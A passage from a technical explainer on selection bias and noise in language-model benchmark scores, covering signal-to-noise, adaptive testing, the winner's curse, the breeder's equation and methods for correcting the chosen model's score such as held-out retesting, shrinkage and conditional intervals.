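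The paper defines a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of a model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by the average of those scores. The ratio of signal to noise explained about 60% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks (63% in the main text, 57% in an appendix). Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well.

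Measuring noise from the last checkpoints requires no extra training. To see whether it could stand in for other kinds of noise, the researchers trained 20 more models with a billion parameters each, varying the initial values in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more between checkpoints also tended to vary more with initial values (R² = 0.82) and with data order (R² = 0.86). Checkpoint noise can therefore be used to identify the noisier benchmarks, but a developer who needs the size of that variation must still train several models. Five checkpoints gave a rough estimate of checkpoint noise. With 20, the estimate was within 20% of the 30-checkpoint figure at least 95% of the time on 34 of 39 benchmarks and averages.

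Heineman and colleagues tried three ways to raise the ratio:

- Averaging the scores of several final checkpoints, for small and large models alike, raised decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%.
- Keeping only the 16 subjects with the highest ratio in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. The researchers tried subsets of many sizes, so some of this gain may itself be luck.
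- Scoring the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, instead of marking its answer right or wrong, helped on 90% of benchmarks. On Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems, decision accuracy rose from 51%, no better than guessing, to 90%.

The last method helps most when small models can solve almost none of the problems. Their accuracies are then all close to zero, but some models still give the correct answer a higher probability than others do.

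This signal-to-noise ratio is not the same as reliability. Its signal depends only on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring models and includes the errors in their scores. Its noise excludes the error from sampling questions, because all the checkpoints answer the same ones. A benchmark can therefore have a smooth training curve and a high ratio even though a different set of questions would favour a different model.

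### Choosing questions to suit the model

A question adds little information about a model that is almost certain to get it right or almost certain to get it wrong. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to reduce variance, with a method adapted from computerised school tests.

They first fitted a statistical model to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks. It gives each question a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a, which measures how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. A language model with ability θ has this chance of answering correctly:

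chance = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (θ − b)))

Every test begins with the same question. After each answer, the program re-estimates the language model's ability and picks the question that is most informative at that level. The information in a question is a² × chance × (1 − chance), where a is the question's discrimination and chance is the language model's chance of answering correctly. The program therefore favours questions with high discrimination that the language model has about an even chance of getting right. The next question is usually harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one. The final score is the estimated ability, not the percentage correct.

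Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on checkpoints from six training runs. They added up the rises and falls in score from one checkpoint to the next and divided the sum by the overall change during training. A curve that only rises gets a value of about 1, and a jagged one gets much more. The averages were:

| Method | 10 questions | 100 questions | 500 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
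| Accuracy on random questions | 29.0 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Estimated ability, random questions | 18.2 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Estimated ability, adaptive questions | 10.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

Most of the benefit at 100 and 500 questions comes from adapting the questions, not from replacing accuracy with estimated ability. Ten well-chosen questions gave a curve about as smooth as 500 random ones. Because a smooth curve can still track the wrong thing, the researchers also checked how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests a similar skill. With 100 questions, the average error in predicted rank fell from 16.9 places to 8.7.

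Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, write that such statistical models of questions take a lot of computation to fit and give predictions with high variance. Hofmann and colleagues also found high variance in an earlier method, TinyBenchmarks, whose 100 fixed questions produced a more jagged curve than 100 random ones (30.5 against 19.8). They attribute this to the fixed selection, and their results support that explanation. However, Bowyer and colleagues aim to predict a model's score on the full benchmark from a small part of it. Even a perfect prediction would leave the error that comes from which questions the benchmark happens to include.

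Adaptive testing also has a weakness when candidates are stronger than all the models used to estimate difficulty. If none of the 102 models solved certain questions, the method can't rank those questions by difficulty, so Hofmann and colleagues recommend regular updates. And because candidates answer different questions, less of their luck cancels out when they are compared, and the comparison depends more on accurate difficulty estimates.

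### Random error and changed test conditions

The wording of a prompt and the choice of judge can also change a score. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) splits the variance of an average score among these and other sources. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark on which other language models judge the answers, differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular answers for another 16.7%. On MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80%, and effects involving the prompt's wording for 2.7%.

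The MMLU result is compatible with Wang's finding that answer noise usually exceeds question noise, because Wang compared pairs of models, where much of the effect of question difficulty cancels. Messing estimated an average accuracy, which question difficulty affects in full. On MMLU, using the model calls to ask each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of allocating them according to Messing's estimates.

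Messing treats prompt wording as a random draw, because users will word their requests in many ways. He treats harnesses as random draws too. This approach suits someone who wants to know how a model would perform across many similar prompts or harnesses. If the test conditions are fixed instead, the model has a different true score with each harness.

Suppose a developer tests one model twice on the same 500 questions, and it scores 60% in a simple harness and 80% in one with better tools. The 20-point gap is not an estimate of random error, because the two scores measure the model under different conditions. More runs would make each score more precise but would not be expected to close the gap. Averaging the scores would give 70%, which describes neither harness. If the developer had tested an old model in the first harness and a new one in the second, the effect of the harness would have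 looked like an improvement in the model.

A better harness can still be a real improvement for users who receive it with the model. To measure that improvement, the developer should test the same model in both harnesses. The developer should keep the harness the same when measuring a change in the model.

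## Calculating how much of the winner's lead is luck

A developer who knows how large the errors are and how much the candidates really differ can use a rule from animal breeding to calculate how much of the winner's lead to expect from luck.

### Why the best score is too high

Suppose two models both have a true score of 70%, and each one's measured score is equally likely to be 2 points too high or 2 points too low. Each measured score is right on average. The developer tests both models and keeps the one that scores higher. If the errors are independent, at least one model scores 72 in three of the four equally likely outcomes, and both score 68 in the fourth. The winner's score therefore averages 71, one point above either model's true score.

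The score would be right on average if the developer had picked the model before the test, but the developer picks the winner because of its score.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the same thing happens with any number of candidates. Here, "the winner" means the model with the highest measured score, and "the best model" means the one with the highest true score. They may be different models.

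1. The error in the winner's score is its measured score minus its true score.
2. The best model's true score is at least as high as the winner's. Subtracting it instead gives a result that is no larger.
3. The winner's measured score is at least as high as the best model's. Replacing it with the best model's measured score again gives a result that is no larger.
4. What remains is the error in the best model's score. This averages zero, because which model is truly best doesn't depend on the test.

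The winner's error is never smaller than a quantity that averages zero, so its average can't be negative. The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent or to follow a bell curve. The average is exactly zero only in special cases, such as when the best model is so far ahead that it always wins.

### From oil leases to the optimizer's curse

Capen, Clapp and Campbell, engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described the problem in a 1971 article about auctions for drilling rights. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) retells their argument. Several companies bid for the same piece of land, which is worth the same to all of them. Their experts' estimates of its value are right on average but vary widely. The companies with the highest estimates tend to bid the most, so the winner is usually one whose experts guessed too high. *On Competitive Bidding* (Oren and Williams, 1975)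 confirmed this with a mathematical model. A company's estimates can be correct on average for all the land it bids on and still be too high for the land it wins.

The winning company may pay more than the land is worth, or it may make a smaller profit than it expected. Thaler counts both as versions of the winner's curse. A developer who keeps the top-scoring model usually suffers only the milder version, because the model is useful but not as good as its score.

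Thaler also describes an experiment in which Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8, to business students. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the winning bid averaged $10.01 across 48 auctions. Selecting the highest bid more than offset the students' tendency to guess low.

In these auctions, the bidders all estimate the value of the same thing, so their estimates differ only through error. A developer's candidate models differ in quality, so a high score is partly evidence of a better model. The developer is more like a manager who estimates the value of several projects and chooses the one with the highest estimate. In 1984, Harrison and March introduced the term "postdecision surprise" for the difference between what such a choice turns out to be worth and what the decision-maker expected.

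*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that decision-makers who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. The optimizer's curse is the same effect as the winner's curse in a benchmark score.

They also calculated how much luck inflates the winner's estimate when the options have equal true values and independent, normally distributed errors. The estimate is too high by 0.56 standard deviations of the error with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. These numbers are the expected maximum of K standard normals, which is the average highest value in K independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It rises more and more slowly as K grows. It is 1.424 for eight options, 1.77 for sixteen and about 2.0 for 27, the number of variants Meta tested before releasing Llama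 4.

### The breeder's equation

If a farmer breeds only the heaviest rams and ewes, their lambs will grow heavier than the flock's average, but their lead will be smaller than their parents' was. Part of the parents' lead came from things they can't pass on, such as a good pasture that year. Breeders predict the lambs' lead by multiplying the parents' average lead by heritability, the share of the variation between animals that parents pass on to their offspring. The same calculation applies to AI systems, with reliability in place of heritability.

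A measured score is a true score plus an error. To derive the equation, assume that the candidates' true scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s. Assume also that the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation e, and that they are independent of the true scores and of each other. Because the errors are independent of the true scores, the variance of the measured scores is s² + e², and the covariance between true and measured scores is s².

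The best straight-line prediction of true scores from measured scores has a slope equal to that covariance divided by the variance of the measured scores. The slope is s² / (s² + e²), which is the reliability. With normal distributions, the line also gives the exact average true score at each measured score. If each lead is a system's distance above the average candidate:

expected true lead = reliability × measured lead

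The equation also applies to the winner because, under these assumptions, the other models' lower scores add no information about its true score once we know its measured score.

The measured scores have a standard deviation of sqrt(s² + e²), so the highest of K scores has an average lead of:

expected measured lead = sqrt(s² + e²) × expected maximum of K standard normals

Multiplying this by the reliability gives the selection effect, with the average candidate as the baseline. The rest of the measured lead is luck.

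### An example with eight models

A developer fine-tunes eight models, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and tests each on 500 questions. Accuracy is near 70%, so the error in each score has a standard deviation of 2.05 points. For now, we treat these errors as independent.

The variance of the measured scores is 4 + 4.2 = 8.2, so their standard deviation is 2.864 points. The reliability is 4 / 8.2, or 0.488. On average, the winner's measured lead over the mean is 2.864 × 1.424 = 4.08 points. Of this, 0.488 × 4.08 = 1.99 points are real and 2.09 are luck.

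These are averages over many such selections. In a single selection where the winner leads by 4.08 points, its true lead could easily be anywhere from about −0.8 to 4.8 points.

Testing more candidates of the same kind increases the real lead and the luck in the same proportion. Adding questions increases the real lead but reduces the luck:

| Candidates | Questions | Measured lead | Real | Luck |
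| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 500 | 4.08 | 1.99 | 2.09 |
| 16 | 500 | 5.06 | 2.47 | 2.59 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 3.52 | 2.31 | 1.21 |
| 8 | 2,000 | 3.20 | 2.53 | 0.67 |

The two middle rows both require 8,000 answers. Doubling the candidates finds a slightly better model but requires training eight more, while doubling the questions gives a measured score much closer to the model's true score. The row with more candidates has the larger measured lead, but more of that lead is luck, so a developer who compared the two plans by the winner's score would overestimate the advantage of having more candidates.

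With a perfect test, the winner's true lead would average 2.85 points. The noisy test sometimes picks the wrong model, which lowers that average by 0.86 points. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing between options in randomised experiments, treats this loss, called regret, separately from the overstated value of the chosen option. Subtracting 2.09 points from the winner's score corrects the overstatement on average, but the loss remains because the developer still has the same model.

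### Heavy tails

The breeder's equation can be badly wrong when a few candidates are very different from the rest. Suppose seven of the eight models have a true score of 70 and the eighth, damaged in training, has a true score of 50. The damaged model makes the variance in true scores large, so the reliability is about 0.9. But the damaged model never wins, and the other seven models' scores differ only by luck.

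The winner's measured lead over the mean of all eight models averages about 5.3 points. Of these, 2.5 are real and come from avoiding the damaged model, and the other 2.8 are luck. The breeder's equation overestimates the real part, putting it at about 4.8 points.

Hu and Tang encountered this problem in models that rewrote their own instructions, because the rewrites were occasionally disastrous. They compared the winner's lead on held-out questions with its lead on the questions used to choose it. The normal formula predicted the ratio of the two with an average error of 0.064. Using the actual distribution of the rewrites' effects reduced it to 0.034.

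A long tail of unusually good candidates has the opposite effect. A model far ahead of the others is then more likely to be exceptionally good, and the normal formula underestimates it. If the errors have long tails instead, perhaps because the marking program occasionally fails, a huge lead is more likely to be a mistake.

### Shared errors

The eight models would normally answer the same questions, so the formula should use only the error specific to each model. Replacing the error variance of 4.2 with the 1.5 from the earlier reliability estimate gives an average measured lead of 3.34 points, of which 2.43 would be real and about 0.9 luck.

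The two models at the start of the section can illustrate the extremes of correlation between errors. If their scores were always too high together or too low together, the winner would score 72 half the time and 68 the other half, so its average score would be correct. If one score were always too high when the other was too low, the winner would always score 72. Smith and Winkler use a similar example, which Ben-Haim reproduces, and expect the correlation to be positive in most cases.

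When candidates are compared with the incumbent, luck in the incumbent's score adds error to every comparison. In Hu and Tang's runs, the part of the error specific to each candidate made up only 44% to 60% of the error variance in such comparisons. A developer who used all of that variance to calculate how much of the winner's lead over the other candidates was luck would overestimate the luck.

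### Near-identical candidates

If all eight models had the same true score, the reliability would be zero. With independent errors, the winner would still lead the average by 2.92 points, purely by luck. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves, for a mathematical model in which candidates are scored on the same series of observations, that differences in true score can only reduce the overstatement.

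The reduction is slower than Smith and Winkler first reported. They simulated a choice between three options whose true values were equally spaced, but the simulation contained a mistake. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, published new figures. The gaps and overstatements below are in standard deviations of the error:

| Gap between neighbouring options | Chance of choosing the best | Overstatement, first published | Overstatement, corrected |
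| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Even when the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time, the chosen option's estimated value is too high by about half a standard deviation. Ben-Haim's 2019 notes still reproduce the original figures, so readers may come across either set.

The gaps also affect how much a longer test helps. Xu and colleagues calculate that when models have equal true scores, halving the overstatement takes about four times as many questions. In the example with eight models, quadrupling the number of questions cuts the luck by about two thirds, from 2.09 points to 0.67, because a longer test also makes it easier to tell apart models that really differ.

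Two neighbouring checkpoints that get the same questions right and wrong count as one candidate, because luck raises or lowers both scores together. If the eight models were four pairs of such checkpoints, the expected maximum would be 1.03 instead of 1.424. If some models' answers overlap more than others', no single K is right, and the developer would have to simulate the selection using the models' answers to each question.

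### How luck shifts credit from improvement to selection

The developer now trains the winner further, and its true score rises by exactly 3.00 points. This increases its true lead over the original average from 1.99 points to 4.99. A test on fresh questions will, on average, show the same 4.99-point lead.

To divide this gain, the developer might take the winner's old selection score as the starting point for training. That score was 4.08 points above the average, so the developer credits selection with 4.08 points and improvement with the remaining 0.91. This overstates the gain from selection by 2.09 points and understates the improvement by the same amount. Luck raised the old score but not the new one, so it looks like a gain from selection and then a loss during training.

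The total is still correct, so checking that the two parts add up won't reveal the mistake. If training had added only 2 points, the winner's score would have fallen slightly, and the developer might have abandoned a training method that worked.

Testing the trained model on the old questions creates a different problem. Some of the winner's luck came from questions that happened to suit it, and those questions may still suit it after training. If all of the luck remained, the final score would be 7.08 points above the original average:

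| Measurement | Selection | Improvement | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True scores | 1.99 | 3.00 | 4.99 |
| Old selection score, then fresh questions | 4.08 | 0.91 | 4.99 |
| Old questions both times, all luck remains | 4.08 | 3.00 | 7.08 |

With the old questions, the calculated improvement is correct in this extreme case because the same luck is in both scores and cancels. But the luck still counts as selection, so the total is too high. If half of the luck remained, the total would be about 6 points, with about 2 credited to improvement.

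How much of the lucky part of the lead remains on a retest depends on where the luck came from. If the model answers the same questions again, luck in the random choice of words disappears, but luck in the choice of questions can persist. The score can also rise if the developer used the model's mistakes on those questions to guide its training, because the model may have learned to answer them without improving as much on others.

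### Accepting a change only when it scores better

Developers often test one change at a time and keep it only if the changed system beats the current one. This rule also favours lucky results, even though developers aren't choosing the best of a group of candidates.

Suppose a change lowers a system's true score by one standard error, which was 1.7 points in the earlier paired comparison of two systems on 500 questions. The changed system can beat the incumbent only if luck adds more than 1.7 points to the measured difference, which happens about 16% of the time. In those cases, luck adds an average of 1.53 standard errors, or 2.6 points. The accepted change therefore appears to raise the score by 0.9 points on average, although it actually lowers it by 1.7.

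Hu and Tang give this case as a warning about self-improving systems. The same calculation works for a change of any size. If d is the true effect in standard errors, the average overstatement after acceptance is:

overstatement = standard error × (height of the standard normal curve at d) / (area under the curve below d)

For d = −1, this is 0.2420 / 0.1587, or about 1.53. Other values of d, with all effects in standard errors, give:

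| True effect | Chance of acceptance | Average measured gain when accepted | Overstatement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 2% | 0.37 | 2.37 |
| −1 | 16% | 0.53 | 1.53 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.06 |

The rule rejects most harmful changes, but it still accepts many if most proposals are harmful. Suppose that out of 100 proposals, 90 would lower the true score by one standard error and 10 would raise it by one. The developer accepts about 14 of the harmful changes and 8 of the helpful ones. On average, each accepted change appears to raise the score by 0.8 standard errors but actually lowers it by about 0.3.

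Developers can also combine the two kinds of selection by testing several candidates and accepting the best one only if it beats the incumbent. If the incumbent in the eight-model example is no better than the average candidate, the winner nearly always beats it, and the acceptance rule adds almost no bias. But suppose the incumbent is truly 4 points better than the average candidate, and the developer knows its score exactly. The winner then beats it only about half the time, when the winner's score is unusually high. In those rounds, luck adds an average of about 2.8 points to the winner's score, instead of 2.09. On average, the accepted winner appears to be 1.5 points better than the incumbent but is actually 1.3 points worse.

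## Correcting the score of the chosen system

Suppose the eight fine-tuned models average 70% and the winner scores 74.08%, matching the typical lead of 4.08 points calculated earlier. About half of that lead is probably luck. The most dependable way to correct the score requires new questions. Other methods use fewer questions but rely on more assumptions.

### Testing again on fresh questions

The developer tests the winner on new questions from the same pool and reports only the new score. The winner's earlier luck doesn't carry over, so the new score is right on average, regardless of how the errors are distributed or how the developer chose the winner.

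The developer must also retest the baseline, because the fresh questions may be harder or easier than the old ones. The developer should choose the baseline in advance and run a paired comparison between it and the chosen system in the same harness. If the baseline is the average candidate, the developer must retest all eight models or a random sample of them.

Measuring the winner's lead over the baseline precisely takes many fresh questions. If the two differ on 15% of questions, the standard error of the lead is 1.7 points on 500 fresh questions, so a true lead of 2 points could easily go undetected. Narrowing the 95% interval to one point either way takes about 5,800 questions. Comparing the winner with the average of all eight models lowers the standard error on 500 questions to about 1.1 points, but takes 4,000 answers instead of 1,000.

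The method fails when the fresh questions influence the choice. If the developer retests the top three models and releases the one with the best new score, the fresh set becomes another selection set, and that score is again too high on average. The same problem occurs if the developer rejects a winner that does poorly on the fresh questions and works down the list until some model does well.

### Splitting the questions

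If no new questions are available, the developer can choose the winner on a random half of the old ones and score it on the other half, as Chang and colleagues did with their checkpoints. Related questions, such as those about one passage, should go into the same half so that luck on that passage doesn't affect both the choice and the score.

The score from the second half is right on average for the model chosen, but the choice itself is worse. With 250 questions instead of 500, the error variance of each score doubles from 4.2 to 8.4 and reliability falls from 0.49 to 0.32. The expected true lead of the winner becomes:

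4 / sqrt(4 + 8.4) × 1.424 = 1.62 points

Selecting on all 500 questions would have gained 1.99 points, so the split costs 0.37 points of real quality. Other splits of the 500 questions give a better choice or a more precise score, but not both:

| Questions for choosing | Questions for scoring | Expected true lead | Standard error of the winner's held-out score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0 | 1.99 | no held-out score |
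| 400 | 100 | 1.87 | 4.6 |
| 250 | 250 | 1.62 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 400 | 1.14 | 2.3 |

*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) makes the same objection to splitting and to methods that add noise to the scores, because both lower the quality of the selected candidate.

The developer can avoid the loss by choosing the model for release on all 500 questions and using splits only to estimate the gain from that choice. An even split then underestimates the gain, because it measures a choice based on 250 questions. Cross-validation reduces this error by dividing the questions into ten parts, holding out each part in turn, and choosing on the remaining 450 questions. Such a choice gains 1.93 points on average, close to the 1.99 gained by choosing on all 500. Cross-validation requires no further testing if the developer has kept every model's answers.

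The winning model often differs between splits, so the average over splits is not the score of any one model. The splits also share questions, so treating them as independent tests would make the result look more precise than it is.

### Repeating every choice inside the split

Splitting removes the winner's luck only if the held-out questions did not influence any of the choices. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) tested what happens when researchers break this rule. They used small classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into two groups and have a few adjustable settings. Some researchers had been breaking the rule by choosing the settings once, with all the data, before splitting it to train and test the classifier.

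Nested cross-validation repeats the choice of settings inside every split:

1. Divide the data into ten parts and set one aside.
2. Using only the other nine parts, compare different settings by a further round of cross-validation and keep the best.
3. Train a classifier with those settings on the nine parts and test it on the tenth.
4. Do the same with each part set aside in turn, and average the results.

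Cawley and Talbot compared choosing a classifier's settings beforehand with nested cross-validation on 13 data sets. Choosing the settings beforehand made the error rate look lower on all 13, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. On a breast cancer data set, for example, the error rate was 26.3% with the settings chosen beforehand and 27.5% with nested cross-validation. The classifier had only two settings to adjust, yet in many cases the bias was as large as the typical difference between competing learning methods.

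They also examined a popular short cut, in which researchers chose settings on the first five of up to 100 splits and used the median values for all of them. Three methods performed about equally well under the full procedure, but one of them appeared significantly better when it alone used the short cut. The short cut also favoured the least reliable ways of choosing settings, because taking a median hid how much the choices varied.

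The short cut gave error rates that were too low even in a simulation with separate data for every step, so reusing test data does not explain all of this bias. The researchers were also measuring a more careful procedure than the one a user would follow, because the median of five choices tends to be better than a single choice.

For large models, the obstacle is the cost of training. Retraining the eight fine-tuned models for each of ten splits would take 80 training runs. But if the models are finished and none of the selection questions influenced their training, the developer only needs to repeat the choice between them.

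### One winner or the whole procedure

The corrected score can refer to two things. One is the true score of the model that won, which matters to someone deciding whether to use that model. The other is the average true score the winners would have if the developer repeated the selection procedure many times, which matters to someone deciding whether to use the procedure again or comparing it with another.

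In the eight-model example, the procedure gains 1.99 points on average. If a particular winner leads by 6 points instead of 4.08, the best estimate of its true lead is 0.488 × 6 = 2.9 points, but the procedure's average gain is still 1.99. Testing the winner on fresh questions estimates that model's true score, while averaging over many splits estimates the result of the procedure.

The developer also needs to define what counts as running the procedure again. It could mean testing the same eight models on new questions, or fine-tuning eight new models and testing those on new questions. The results vary more in the second case because the models change too.

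### SIREN

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, apply this distinction to tuners, programs that search for better instructions or example answers for a language model. Ideally, they would estimate the average score on fresh questions if someone ran the tuner again and used whatever it returned. Their method, SIREN, is narrower. It keeps the tuner's shortlist of candidates fixed and estimates how well a particular rule for choosing among them performs.

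SIREN needs a pool of questions that the tuner has not used. It works as follows:

1. Freeze the shortlist when the tuner finishes.
2. Split the pool at random into two halves, and score every candidate on one half.
3. Turn those scores into weights, with more weight for higher scores.
4. Score every candidate on the other half, and take the weighted average.
5. Repeat with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

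The weight of a candidate is exp(score / T) divided by the sum of exp(score / T) over the shortlist. When T is close to zero, nearly all the weight goes to the top candidate, and when T is large, the weights are almost equal. The weighted average score is the expected score when a developer picks a candidate at random with these weights as probabilities.

SIREN calculates its confidence interval with a form of bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by reweighting or resampling the data. It first estimates how much each question affected the result, either through the held-out scores or by changing the weights. Then, 2,000 times, it multiplies these effects by random numbers and adds them up. The spread of the totals gives the interval. In simulations, redrawing the questions and repeating all the splits gave intervals within 0.8% of the width of SIREN's, but took about 38 times as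 long. Using five splits instead of one narrowed the intervals by 22%, while going from five to ten narrowed them by only another 4%.

The method uses gradual weights because a strict choice of the top score can switch from one candidate to another after a tiny change in the scores, and the formula for the margin of error doesn't account for those switches. In a simulation with two candidates of similar quality, 95% intervals contained the right value as little as 89.8% of the time with the strict choice, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% with gradual weights.

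Another simulation gave every candidate the same true score. On 500 questions, the best of three candidates scored 1.5 points too high on average, and the best of 50 scored 4.0 points too high. A system with 50 candidates outscored an equally good system with three in 94% of trials. SIREN's average error was at most 0.3 points.

### What SIREN found on MMLU-Pro

Zhang and colleagues then tested 11 openly available models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They used two tuners, random search and DSPy, each with four limits on how much text the models could process. This made 176 combinations of subject, tuner, model and limit. Random search kept ten candidates and DSPy kept six. The evaluation pools held more than 1,000 questions each.

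The researchers calculated a reference value for SIREN's weighted rule from 100,000 random splits and compared four ways of reporting a score with it. The average differences, in percentage points, were:

| Subject and tuner | Best score on the whole pool | Strict choice, one split | Strict choice, ten splits | SIREN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +1.48 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
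| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.37 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.73 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.43 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

In 167 of the 176 combinations, SIREN agreed with the reference on whether tuning had beaten the default instructions. The best score on the whole pool agreed in only 109.

Most of the difference between these figures comes from the reference, so they are weaker evidence against reporting the best score than they appear. T was 1 in these experiments, and scores ran from 0 to 1, so the weights were almost equal. If one candidate scores 40% and nine others score 30%, the best gets a weight of 10.9% and each of the others 9.9%. SIREN would report about 31%, even if the best candidate would score 40% on new questions.

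For example, SIREN reported 21.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in mathematics with random search and the lowest limit. The winners of ten strict choices averaged 32.3% on held-out questions, and the default instructions scored 32.5%. A developer who planned to use the winner would conclude from SIREN's figure that tuning had done serious harm, even though the winner was about as good as the default.

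Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison mixes estimation error with differences between the selection rules. When they compared each method with the fresh-data score of its own rule, the best score on the whole pool was off by an average of 0.22 points and SIREN by 0.24. Both got the direction of the change right in 165 of 176 combinations. With over 1,000 questions and at most ten candidates, luck therefore accounted for little of the differences in the table. A lower T would make SIREN more useful here by bringing its weighted rule closer to choosing the winner, but near-ties would then make its intervals less reliable.

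SIREN's margin of error also excludes variation between runs of the tuner, because the shortlist is fixed. Zhang and colleagues leave searches with no fixed shortlist to future work. Their estimates for law were 0.66 points higher than the result of a separate test of the same weighted rule.

### Shrinking scores towards the average

Shrinkage corrects the winner's score without holding back any questions. It applies the breeder's equation to each candidate:

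corrected score = group average + reliability × (measured score − group average)

The winner's corrected score is 72.0%. Statisticians call this correction an empirical Bayes method because the developer uses the candidates' own scores to estimate which true scores are typical.

Shrinkage can also change the ranking when models have answered different numbers of questions. In a group with the same average and spread, a score of 75% on 100 questions has a reliability of 0.16 and is corrected to 70.8%. A score of 73% on 1,000 questions has a reliability of 0.66 and is corrected to 72.0%, so the model with the lower original score ranks higher after correction.

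With only eight candidates, the estimate of reliability is very uncertain. The variance of their measured scores should be about 8.2, but by chance it could easily be 5 or 12. With a variance of 5, the developer would estimate a reliability of 0.16 and reduce the winner's lead to 0.7 points. With a variance of 12, the estimate would be 0.65 and the lead 2.7 points. Results from earlier batches of similar models would give a steadier estimate.

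Efron and Morris point out that shrinkage can be badly wrong when a candidate's true score is far from the group average, and they propose compromises between the corrected and uncorrected scores. A simple one is to limit how far the correction can move a score. Suppose a model trained by a new method is truly 10 points better than the group. With a reliability of 0.488, shrinkage would reduce its lead to only 4.9 points. If the developer never moves a score by more than one standard error, 2.05 points, the model keeps a lead of about 8. The limit hardly affects the ordinary winner, whose correction falls from 2.09 points to 2.05.

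Shrinkage corrects a model's lead over the group average but not the average itself. If all eight models took the same unusually easy test, that average is too high, and so is every corrected score.

### Tweedie's formula

The breeder's equation assumes that true scores follow a normal distribution. Tweedie's formula, which Robbins first reported in 1956, drops this assumption but still needs normally distributed errors. Bradley Efron examined it as a correction for selection in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011). The formula is:

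expected true score = measured score + error variance × slope of log p

Here p is the density of measured scores, a smooth curve that shows how common each score is. If scores slightly below the winner's are much more common than scores slightly above it, the slope is negative. The winner is then more likely to be a weaker system with good luck than a stronger one with bad luck, so the formula lowers its score.

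If the scores are normally distributed, the slope is −(measured score − group average) / variance of measured scores. For the winner among the eight models, that is −4.08 / 8.2, or about −0.50. Multiplying by the error variance of 4.2 gives a correction of −2.09 points, the same as shrinkage. With other distributions, the two methods can differ, and the formula can leave an exceptional system's score almost unchanged if the curve is flat near that score.

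The developer needs to know only how measured scores are distributed, not how true scores are. But the slope is hardest to estimate at the edge of the distribution, where the winning score lies, because there are few other scores there. Geneticists can use the formula because they test a great many genetic variants at once. It might also work for a large collection of models, but eight scores are far too few.

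### Intervals that allow for the choice

An ordinary 95% interval for the winner's true score runs from 70.1% to 78.1%. It doesn't account for the fact that the developer would have reported another model if this one had scored lower. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey developed intervals that do in *Inference on Winners* (2024).

In the simplest case, the errors are independent and normal with a known standard error, e. Let x be the winner's measured score and c the runner-up's. The winner had to score above c, or the developer would not have chosen it. If its true score is m, the chance that it would score x or more, given that it scored above c, is:

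chance = Φ((m − x) / e) / Φ((m − c) / e)

Φ is the area under the standard normal curve below a given value. The 95% conditional interval contains every value of m for which this chance is between 2.5% and 97.5%. For a winner at 74.08%, the interval depends heavily on the runner-up:

| Winner's lead over the runner-up | Ordinary interval | Conditional interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8.0 points | 70.1 to 78.1 | 70.0 to 78.1 |
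| 1.6 points | 70.1 to 78.1 | 64.2 to 78.0 |
| 0.2 points | 70.1 to 78.1 | below 0 to 76.2 |

A lead of 1.6 points is typical for the best of these eight models. When the winner is far ahead, it would have won even with a somewhat lower score, so the correction is tiny. When it barely wins, it could be a much weaker model that had just enough luck to beat the runner-up, so the calculation can't rule out very low true scores.

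*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) calls this the "exploding interval problem" and explains it simply with p-values. The winner's p-value is the chance that a model with a true score of 70% would do at least as well as the winner did, and the runner-up's is calculated the same way. These p-values are 0.023 and 0.117. To conclude that the winner's true score is above 70%, a conditional test at the 10% level requires the winner's p-value to be less than a tenth of the runner-up's. It is about a fifth, so the winner fails, although it would easily pass an ordinary test.

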